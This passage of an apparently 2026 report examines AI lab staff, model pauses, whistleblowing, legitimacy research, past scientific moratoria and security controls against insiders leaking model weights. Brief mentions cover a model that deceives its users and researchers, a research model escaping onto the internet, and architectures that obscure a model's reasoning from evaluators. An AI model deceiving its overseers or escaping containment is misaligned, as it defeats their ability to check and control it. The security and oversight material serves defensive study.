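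The accusations concern information about how models work, and nobody has accused the three of publishing weights. In a letter on 8 October, they asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help because current staff can't easily tell an authorised conversation from one that could get them sacked. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

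### An employee who thinks the danger is a pretext

Suppose an engineer has seen a withheld model pass every safety test she knows of, but her company says the model is too dangerous to release. She suspects that managers want to protect sales of an older model or persuade investors that they have built something extraordinary.

SB 53 may help her more than she expects. It bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. If she has evidence that managers knew the model was safe, she can report a suspected violation to the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law would protect her even if risk is not part of her job, and the trade-secret immunity would let her show confidential test results to an official or a lawyer.

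Under SB 53, a large developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But the attorney general can't use the law to order the company to release the model, and the good-faith exception protects managers who were merely too cautious. An insider would have to show that the company lied, which is harder than showing that she disagreed with it.

If the lie was aimed at investors, she could also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, which sometimes pays whistleblowers. The regulator has settled charges against two investment advisers who overstated their use of AI. Legal 500 calls this "AI washing", and a company that exaggerated its model's abilities by calling it dangerous might be doing something similar.

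Most people in her position will have a suspicion and no proof. They can still object in several ways.

An insider who opposes withholding a model can start by asking for the evidence behind the decision. If she has seen it and still disagrees, she can put her objections in writing to senior managers or the board. The company has more reason to listen to her than to colleagues who want more caution, because it loses revenue while it withholds the model. Internal complaints can still take years to have an effect, as OpenAI staff who complained about weak security found.

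**Independent testing** suits her complaint best, because the disagreement is about a fact. She could ask the company to let METR or a government institute evaluate the model and publish a conclusion. Anthropic agreed in the autumn to give METR staff access similar to its employees', except to sensitive subjects such as model designs. The company still has some control over what the public learns. After a pilot at OpenAI, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

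**Open letters** have a mixed record. OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the October letter's recommendations, but it did not rehire the three people who wrote it. Altman and Amodei both endorsed the idea of slowing development after more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though a highly publicised resignation at Anthropic and the Hugging Face break-in had also put pressure on them. A letter about one model would probably attract fewer signatures. An insider could write such a letter without revealing secrets if the company had already announced that it was withholding the model.

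**Going to court** can work if the company may have broken a legal duty. Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees filed a brief in 2025 opposing the company's plan to end its non-profit parent's control. The next month, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. It credited talks with civic leaders and two state attorneys general, so the brief may have made little difference. An engineer who simply thinks a model should be on sale has no obvious legal claim.

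**Resigning** lets her criticise the company more freely, although she still has a duty to keep its secrets. She should read any exit agreement carefully. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A well-known researcher who resigns over a decision can attract a lot of attention, but most engineers would get much less.

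All of these could fail, and the model would stay private. But if she was wrong about its safety, her colleagues or the outside testers would have had a chance to find out before anyone else could use it.

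## Whether staff accept a pause as legitimate

An engineer who argues against a pause and loses may go along with it, even though she still thinks it is a mistake, because she believes the right people made the decision in a proper way. Social scientists call that belief *legitimacy*. Tom Tyler, a psychologist at New York University, studied why people obey the law and then why employees follow company rules. His 2005 paper, *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, describes a legitimate company as one whose staff think it is entitled to have its rules obeyed.

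### Accepting a decision one thinks is wrong

Staff also refrain from leaking a withheld model for reasons other than legitimacy. They may agree that the model is dangerous, but new test results could change their minds. They may fear prison, but that deters only people who expect to be caught. Or they may be loyal to the chief executive, who could resign. An employee who thinks the company had the right to decide can come to think the model is safe and still not leak the weights.

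A decision can be legitimate and still be wrong. Staff who defer to a cautious management would probably also defer to a reckless one, so a company could rely on that deference to release a model it ought to hold back.

Tyler contrasts two ways to get employees to follow rules. Under *command and control*, a company monitors its staff and punishes those who misbehave. Under *self-regulation*, staff follow the rules because they think they should, whether because they see the company's authority as legitimate or because its values match their own. He argues that people see authority as legitimate mainly when it treats them fairly, and that they judge fairness more by how managers reach decisions than by whether they like the results. If he is right, a company that decides fairly can get staff to accept a pause even when it hurts them.

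### Tyler and Blader's studies of employees

Tyler tested this with Steven Blader in two studies published in 2005, which they summarised for NYU Stern. The first surveyed 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank. On average, they were 42 years old, had been with the firm for 13 years and earned $84,000. They rated how often they followed their supervisor's policies (compliance), followed policies when nobody would know (deference) and neglected the rules (rule-breaking).

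The researchers measured legitimacy by asking employees whether they agreed with statements such as "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". Other questions covered shared values, how closely supervisors watched employees, and how much being caught would hurt.

The second study covered 4,430 employees of many American companies, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*. Since people may not be honest about their own rule-breaking, 831 supervisors also rated employees.

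Among the bank staff, legitimacy and shared values predicted rule-following better than surveillance and punishment did. Results were mostly similar in the larger study, though legitimacy seemed to matter somewhat more than shared values. But employees who expected supervisors to notice their behaviour also followed the rules more. In employees' own reports, surveillance and punishment mattered more than legitimacy and shared values for simple compliance, the opposite of what Blader and Tyler had predicted. For deference and rule-breaking, legitimacy and shared values still mattered more.

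Tyler also cites his earlier workplace research with Blader, in which they estimated that incentives accounted for around 10% of the variance in employees' behaviour. Legitimacy could explain some of the remaining 90%, but this estimate doesn't show that it does.

These results are weaker evidence about leaks than they first appear. Both studies were surveys, and people who like their jobs may call the company legitimate and also follow its rules without one causing the other. The statement about disobeying supervisors comes close to measuring obedience itself. The surveys also measured everyday habits, such as following instructions, while a leak would be a single extreme act by someone who may have followed every other rule for years.

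The Institute for Public Relations concludes from the research that the two approaches cannot work together, because surveillance undermines people's own wish to follow rules. Tyler is more moderate. He thinks surveillance can signal distrust, but he found that the two kinds of motive together explain behaviour better than either alone. A company that guards dangerous weights can't give up surveillance, so it has to hope the two approaches can be combined.

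### What would make a pause look legitimate

Tyler says that employees judge whether managers are neutral, rely on facts and apply rules consistently, and also how managers treat people. They judge both the company's formal rules and their own supervisors, and tend to rate their supervisors as fairer. A researcher may therefore accept a pause more easily if it is explained by a team leader who can answer questions than if it is announced in a message to the whole company.

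Staff would ask who decided on the pause. A chief executive normally has the authority to delay a product, but signers of the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* disagreed about who should control the pace of AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought democratic processes should decide, not individual laboratories. His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusts what governments might do with such powerful technology. Both comments appear in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the letter's signers and comments saved on the day the letter came out.

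Governments have already restricted some AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its abilities. She describes a government that restricted some models and released others with few rules and little transparency. Staff could accept that the government had the legal power to do this and still think it used that power arbitrarily.

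**Staff would want reasons they could check.** Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the break-in at Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Everyone at OpenAI could see that the break-in had happened, but staff would have to take more on trust if the reason for a pause were a forecast that a model might help someone make a weapon. A company can't show dangerous test results to everybody, but it could let sceptical teams choose a colleague to read them and report back on whether the results support the decision.

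**Dissenters would want a hearing.** Staff need a chance to give their objections to somebody who can change the decision, but they don't need a vote. Tyler doesn't think fair procedure requires everyone to take part. In an emergency, the hearing may have to come after the decision. When OpenAI's research model got onto the internet on 20 September, it would have been foolish to hold a meeting before stopping it, but there was time to consult people before deciding how long the halt should last.

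Staff can usually tell when managers have already made up their minds, so asking for comments on a pause that the company does not intend to change may do more damage than simply announcing it.

Staff would want to know how the pause ends. Amodei's January date for restarting pretraining depends on progress in safety and security. According to Infobae, OpenAI said on 18 November that it now requires stronger evidence that a model is behaving as intended during training. Neither company said how much progress or evidence would be enough.

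A precise test would be easier for staff to check, but teams might train a model to pass it without making the model safer, and testers might find a danger that nobody had thought to include. A company could instead say which evidence it will consider, who will judge it and on what date, which would give insiders who disagree a date to wait for.

**Staff would compare their treatment with other people's.** Forlini reported that work on customer products continued during the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August. That may have been sensible, because the danger came from training, but a researcher whose experiments had stopped could conclude that the company cared about safety only until it affected revenue. A pause looks fairer if the company applies the same rule to a famous scientist's project as to a junior engineer's.

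### When only some people get the model

A company can withhold a model from the public while its own staff use it or selected customers pay for it. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis using a model that nobody outside the company could use. Anthropic chose about 40 large firms to receive Claude Mythos Preview. A supporter of open weights might ask why only these staff and customers can be trusted.

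Unequal access to a withheld model is fair when the rule for access follows from the reason for withholding it. If a company withholds a model because criminals could use it to attack software, it makes sense to give the model first to the people who maintain that software. It makes much less sense to sell it to a bank that wants better trading advice, unless the company can explain why the bank's use carries no risk.

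A model that deceives its users could also deceive the company's own researchers. If the researchers kept using it for everyday work, colleagues could reasonably doubt that deception was the real reason for keeping it from the public. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Studying such a model under supervision is easier to defend, because the purpose is to find out what is wrong with it.

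OpenAI treated one model more evenly. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it, so staff could not say that managers were keeping it for themselves. The choice may have been easy because OpenAI had never meant to release the prototype.

Some insiders want unequal access to become permanent. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *Stop training new models* also reports the idea, along with researchers' warning that testing and using such models internally is also risky.

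Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment on the July letter that if rules covered only public models, the most advanced abilities could move into private systems that only a select few could use, and "we may slow access without slowing the frontier". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. He signed because he thought careful planning could produce something better.

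Staff might still like an arrangement that kept the best models private, since they would be among the few people able to use them. Resentment seems more likely among contractors, teams that lose access and people who object to concentrated power on principle. Keeping the best models private would give that last group stronger evidence of concentrated power than anything a company did in 2026, and a motive to leak that a short, equal pause would not.

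### What staff are known to think

#### The July letter

thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that, by the day after publication, 1,224 people had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The total later reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, one of the safety researchers OpenAI later fired, guessed in a post quoted by thezvi that this was about 8–10% of all employees at the leading companies.

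Support was uneven between companies. akrolsmir's copy lists 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it went public in November, and probably fewer in July, so at least a tenth of its staff had signed by then. The views of people who did not sign are unknown, since they may have opposed the letter, missed it, disliked petitions or worried about their jobs. Of the signers, 267 withheld their names.

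The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party's support.

Several signers objected to a pause by one company alone. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, thought the United States should avoid slowing down "while competitors continue to advance". Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Someone who holds that view could sign the letter in July and still think in November that Anthropic was wrong to delay its own training. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also describes how much the signers disagreed.

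Some people who stood to lose work in a pause did not oppose slowing down. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, signed the letter and wrote that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down deliberately. Four months later, Anthropic delayed his team's next big project. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Their comments don't show what the rest of their teams thought.

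#### Pressure from below

Senior researchers also have unusual power over their employers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best ones are so scarce that executives have to take their views seriously. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation. OpenAI told Curi that internal debate was healthy, but that its policies depended mainly on what it was seeing in its own technology.

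This suggests that management listens to some staff, though mostly to prominent people who want more caution. A contractor who thinks a pause is pointless has much less influence. Even prominent staff can't be sure how much they can safely say. According to thezvi, Tomek Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI later fired him. It denies that his criticism was the reason, but other employees may have become more careful about what they say.

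The sources Mills quoted in November also leaned towards caution. Some thought their companies should stop training new models, and employees at several companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were. Such people would probably welcome a pause but doubt that managers would keep to it. However, these sources chose to talk to a journalist about safety, and although there were more than two dozen of them, they are a small part of two large workforces.

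Older evidence points the same way but is less direct. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, described in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% somewhat or strongly agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question was hypothetical, and no respondent had to give up a project by agreeing.

#### The missing opponents

Staff who think the 2026 pauses were a mistake have rarely said so under their own names. The nearest public statements come from signers with reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thought trying to pace AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good without proper care, but he signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

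Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, openly opposed an earlier proposal for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. LeCun refused to sign, and the following month he and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, held an online discussion about why they thought the pause was a bad idea. LeCun accepted that governments might regulate products but objected to their slowing down research. He risked less than an engineer who criticised her own company's decision would, because he was famous and Meta had no plans to pause.

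Critics of the 2026 pauses may have stayed silent for several reasons. The pauses were short, so critics could expect to be back at work within weeks, and complaining about safety measures just after a break-in would have looked bad. Because chief executives and hundreds of colleagues were calling for caution, critics may also have underestimated how many others shared their view. A lack of objections therefore doesn't show that a company has convinced everyone. An anonymous staff survey would provide better evidence, especially with separate questions about whether people agreed with the pause and whether they thought managers had decided it fairly.

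### OpenAI, November 2023

The best-known case of AI staff rejecting a decision from above concerned the dismissal of a chief executive, not a pause. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman lost his seat as chairman the same day and resigned. Over the weekend staff and investors pressed the board to reverse the dismissal, but it appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive.

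On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their accusation. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed the letter and said he regretted his part. By Wednesday Altman was returning as chief executive under a mostly new board.

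The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board, agreed, but found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. The staff received a one-line reason that they could not check. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said that he had repeatedly misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. If the board had told staff this in November 2023, some of them might have hesitated to sign the letter.

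Staff also had reasons unrelated to procedure. Many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened it. Others admired Altman, feared that the company would collapse, or may have signed because everyone around them had. Microsoft had also offered them jobs, which made it easier to threaten to leave. It is impossible to say how many would have accepted a better-explained dismissal.

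If a board or a government imposed a pause against the chief executive's wishes, staff might side with the executive, even if the reasons for the pause were sound. This could happen if they heard only that the board had lost confidence in a model's safety. In 2026 Altman and Amodei ordered the pauses themselves, so staff loyalty to them probably made employees more willing to accept the pauses. That support might not outlast a change of leader.

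The staff openly threatened to resign together, and the threat worked within days. A group with that much power has little reason to leak weights. An employee who might leak them is more likely to be one of a few who dislike a pause that most colleagues accept, and whose resignation would change nothing.

### Scientists who stopped their own work

Scientific moratoria are the closest thing to a long record of researchers accepting a pause. In the recombinant DNA moratorium, the scientists who stopped were largely the ones who had asked for it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, postponed one of his own experiments in 1971 after a colleague warned that it might create a dangerous bacterium. In 1974 he and ten others, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments,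 although the signers had as much to lose as anyone.

The letter covered particular kinds of experiment and proposed an international meeting to decide what should come next. About 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975, where they could argue over the rules that would replace the pause. Some thought the rules unnecessary. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now wanted the restrictions lifted. The meeting agreed instead to match the precautions to the danger of each experiment.

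Outsiders were less satisfied. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private. An AI company could have the same problem if only its staff had a say in a pause, because they might see the decision as legitimate while other people it affects do not. The scientists' acceptance also didn't prevent every breach. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing rivals to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government had not yet certified for the work. They later destroyed the material and repeated the experiment with an approved version.

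#### Bird flu, 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked them to leave key details out of their papers. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss them.

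The pause lasted a year, six times as long as planned. The researchers ended it in January 2013 in countries that had settled their rules, but those who depended on American funding had to wait longer. By then both teams had published their papers in full, after the advisory board changed its mind. Nobody has reported that a laboratory broke the pause, but only a few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders had signed the announcement themselves. An engineer who accepted a six-week delay that her managers simply announced might be less patient if it were also extended sixfold.

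#### He Jiankui, 2018

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, showed what can happen when nobody is in charge of a moratorium. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. They did not say how to measure that agreement or who would announce it.

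In November 2018, He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He presented this as responsible medical work for families affected by the virus, but other scientists condemned it almost immediately. A Chinese court found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical approval documents, and in December 2019 sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody knows how the changes may affect the children over their lives. Like a leak of model weights, his act took only a few people and could not be undone.

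The consensus relied on the judgement of each scientist able to do the work, and He had not helped to write it. A company's pause is stronger in that respect, because its staff know who made the rule and have signed contracts. But some of He's colleagues knew about the project and could not or did not stop it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email months before the announcement. The Associated Press later reported that Mello had expressed his disapproval to He and asked to be kept out of it. Mello may have had no obvious person to tell. An employee who hears a colleague talk about publishing a withheld model needs to know whom to warn and to think the pause is worth protecting.

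## Limiting who can reach the weights

A developer cannot know in advance which employees would publish a withheld model, but it can lower the risk by reducing the number who could. Most people who work on a model don't need a copy of it. A tester needs the model's answers, and an engineer who keeps the model running for customers needs to start and stop the programs that load the weights.

### RAND's security levels

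Much of the vocabulary for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to the strongest attackers that a system could probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies and only two of whom specialised in insider threats.

| Level | Attackers | Measures that affect insiders |
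|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; records that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on the number of people; approval by several people; limits on outgoing data; repeated screening |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | Occasional integrity tests for staff; data limits built into hardware |
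| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervised access for everyone; storage with no network connection |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company at SL2 could therefore have good defences against ordinary hackers but little to stop an employee from leaking the weights. The report groups insiders with criminal gangs because strong defences against either cost about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

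The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. It offered the levels as guidance, not as a standard for certifying companies.

### What each restriction is for

At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own programs on the weights, with a limit on how much data they could take out. At most 50 could work directly with the weights on a computer cut off from outside networks, and at most 20 could make copies. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

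Giving few people access to the weights also helps against outsiders who take over an employee's account, because the intruder can reach only what that employee could. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach some of the company's internal systems, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

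Requiring a second person's approval prevents anyone from opening the weights on their own authority. Anthropic applies this rule to requests for access. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each complete copy. Of all the restrictions, requiring approval does the most to counter the unilateralist's curse, because a leaker has to persuade or mislead a colleague. If one employee in a thousand were willing to leak the weights, and willingness were independent, the chance that both members of a given pair were willing would be one in a million. The real protection is weaker, because approvers can judge only the reason they are given, and someone who approves requests every day may stop reading them closely.

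A company can also let people work on a model without giving them a copy. RAND recommends that staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Many would send in text and get text back, as customers do. Researchers who train the model could send in data and receive results without seeing the weights. But many tools need full access to the weights, including popular software for *interpretability*, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. For such work, the report suggests an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices.

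Limits on outgoing data rely on the strongest models being enormous. RAND gives the example of a researcher who is allowed to take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, copying a 1-terabyte model would take about 83 years. The limit needs a wide margin because a compressed copy can be much smaller than the original, as Miqu's was. If much smaller models became dangerous, the limit might stop being useful. The experts disagreed about whether such limits could work without hindering legitimate research.

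Access logs record who used the weights and when. An automatic alert may stop somebody while they are copying a model, but a log that people read later can only help to identify the leaker, as Miqu's watermark may have done. Logs can also deter people, which is why RAND wants companies to tell employees about the monitoring, although some will resent it. They are less likely to deter someone who intends to leak a model openly and accept the consequences.

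Colleagues may notice warning signs before software detects them. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had seen worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. RAND's SL3 measures therefore include training staff to recognise and report such signs.

Separating projects, or *compartmentalisation*, prevents people on one project from opening another's files. A developer could give a withheld model its own compartment, so that someone hired to work on a shopping assistant would have no access to it. During a pause, however, staff outside the compartment have to take the reasons for withholding the model on trust.

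### What the companies have adopted

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ties the security measures for a model to how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) reproduces the company's October 2024 plans for safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The plans included several levels of clearance, research tools that give no direct access to weights, temporary permissions that an employee must justify and a colleague must approve, and fake model weights that would reveal an intruder.

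Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. Security systems could block suspicious traffic, and the company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that nobody could easily copy a model before being caught. It said it still had to improve its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats".

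Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights, and users of privileged accounts must verify their identity again every hour. Technical controls also prevent people from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's secure area.

The same report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop. The term is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access, which is nearly everyone who could leak a model. The controls still apply to these insiders and probably make a leak harder, but Anthropic said that defending against such insiders would take more investment in security than it had made.

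Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. According to Anthropic's record, the policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for or under pressure from a government. After the change, the standard no longer promised to stop an ordinary engineer with access who held a grudge or believed strongly in open weights.

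In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi read the February 2026 rewrite of the policy as a move in the other direction. thezvi reports that the rewrite calls for protection against insiders, and that Anthropic recommends the whole industry defend against them "up to and including the CEO", with SL4 as the reference. The two documents are compatible if the policy describes a goal and the Risk Report describes what Anthropic had achieved so far.

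Anthropic changed its account of weight security again in its August 2026 risk report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), concern about models' hacking ability was the most common reason for that edition's changes, including those to the part on weights.

OpenAI told Reuters in November 2026 that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

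*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the highest security level into requirements for AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach that level. Both proposals are mainly about foreign states, but supervised access and isolated storage would restrain insiders too.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the approach to the methods and know-how behind the models and proposes five levels of protection for them. These insights are harder to contain than weights. A company can keep weights in a few places, but insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee may give one away in a short conversation.

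### Evidence of weak protection

The five people who told Reuters about staff complaints at OpenAI said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, according to The Indian Express, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged people from searching it, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

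Three people told Reuters that the company had not regularly checked the security of its internal tools, including the restricted environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often changed these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always tested for security problems.

OpenAI replied that its main code store did not contain the weights or other critical details of its models. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and after Reuters asked for comment it announced plans for another "internal security sprint". If its account is right, the complaints show that many employees could learn how OpenAI's models worked, but they are much weaker evidence that many could have leaked the weights. The critics were anonymous and some of their complaints were years old, but the Hacktron researchers reached the same code store in the July break-in, which suggests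 that the problem remained.

OpenAI had also dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, whose job was to stop employees from passing on company secrets, including model weights, according to a 2025 report in The Information cited in Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. The number of dismissals and the replacement arrangements are not public, so the cuts could have been a reorganisation or a real loss of protection.

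Anthropic has had lapses too. It disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on some contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web covered the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters restrict what people can do with a model, not who can copy it. But Anthropic took eleven months to notice that a safeguard wasn't covering one group of insiders, and the same could happen with a rule limiting access to the weights.

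Practice across the industry may also have lagged behind the recommendations. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected them to move the weights into data centres. RAND rules out such storage from SL2 upwards.

### What a pause changes

A model on sale is hard to isolate because it has to be available at all hours. Anthropic's main commercial models run on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own. The developer of a withheld model can keep it off those services, deny access to the engineers who would have run it for customers, and store it on machines with no outside connection. RAND exempts models in commercial use from complete isolation even at SL5, so a withheld model could have stronger protection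 than any model a company sells.

A developer can gain more this way if it stops using the model itself, as OpenAI did with the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. A model that staff use every day still needs machines to run on and people to maintain them. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that the company has no plans to sell, according to The Next Web. If staff rely on such a model for research, not selling it keeps customers from using it but may remove only a few of the people who can reach its weights.

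Temporary permissions make it easier to reduce access during a pause. If access expires unless somebody renews it, a company can let it lapse for staff on a paused project without accusing anyone of disloyalty. Some of the Anthropic staff who changed jobs in November could have lost their old access this way. A company that grants permanent access has to take it away person by person, often from people who are already unhappy about the pause.

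Developers often withhold a model so that they can study it, and studying it requires access. Interpretability researchers may need the weights themselves, and people testing for deception may want versions without the usual guardrails. A pause can therefore give more safety researchers sensitive access while fewer engineers have it. The researchers could continue this work on an isolated computer, though more slowly.

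#### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators need access too, because otherwise a developer is the only judge of whether its reasons for a pause are sound. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means, so companies have largely negotiated their own terms.

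On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the most generous arrangement so far. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of its models.

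Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

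METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the part of the August Risk Report about chemical and biological weapons.

Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic excluded architectures because it thought they had a high risk of leaking. RAND also considers a design harder to protect than weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many people need to know it. But the exclusion doesn't do much to prevent a leak of weights. METR's work also doesn't obviously require a copy of a model, and giving six more people the same access as risk assessors would add little danger if those assessors can't copy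 weights.

The exclusion could hide information that matters to safety. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn feared new architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to follow. An evaluator who can't see the design may be unable to tell whether a model has that problem or how serious it is. A person familiar with earlier dealings between evaluators and laboratories told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions.

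OpenAI had the same disagreement internally before METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, and OpenAI allowed only a limited inquiry, according to Hindustan Times. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose the limits they place on evaluators. Private interviews would also give an employee who thinks a pause is unjustified someone independent to talk to, without either of them handling the weights.

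### People the restrictions cannot stop

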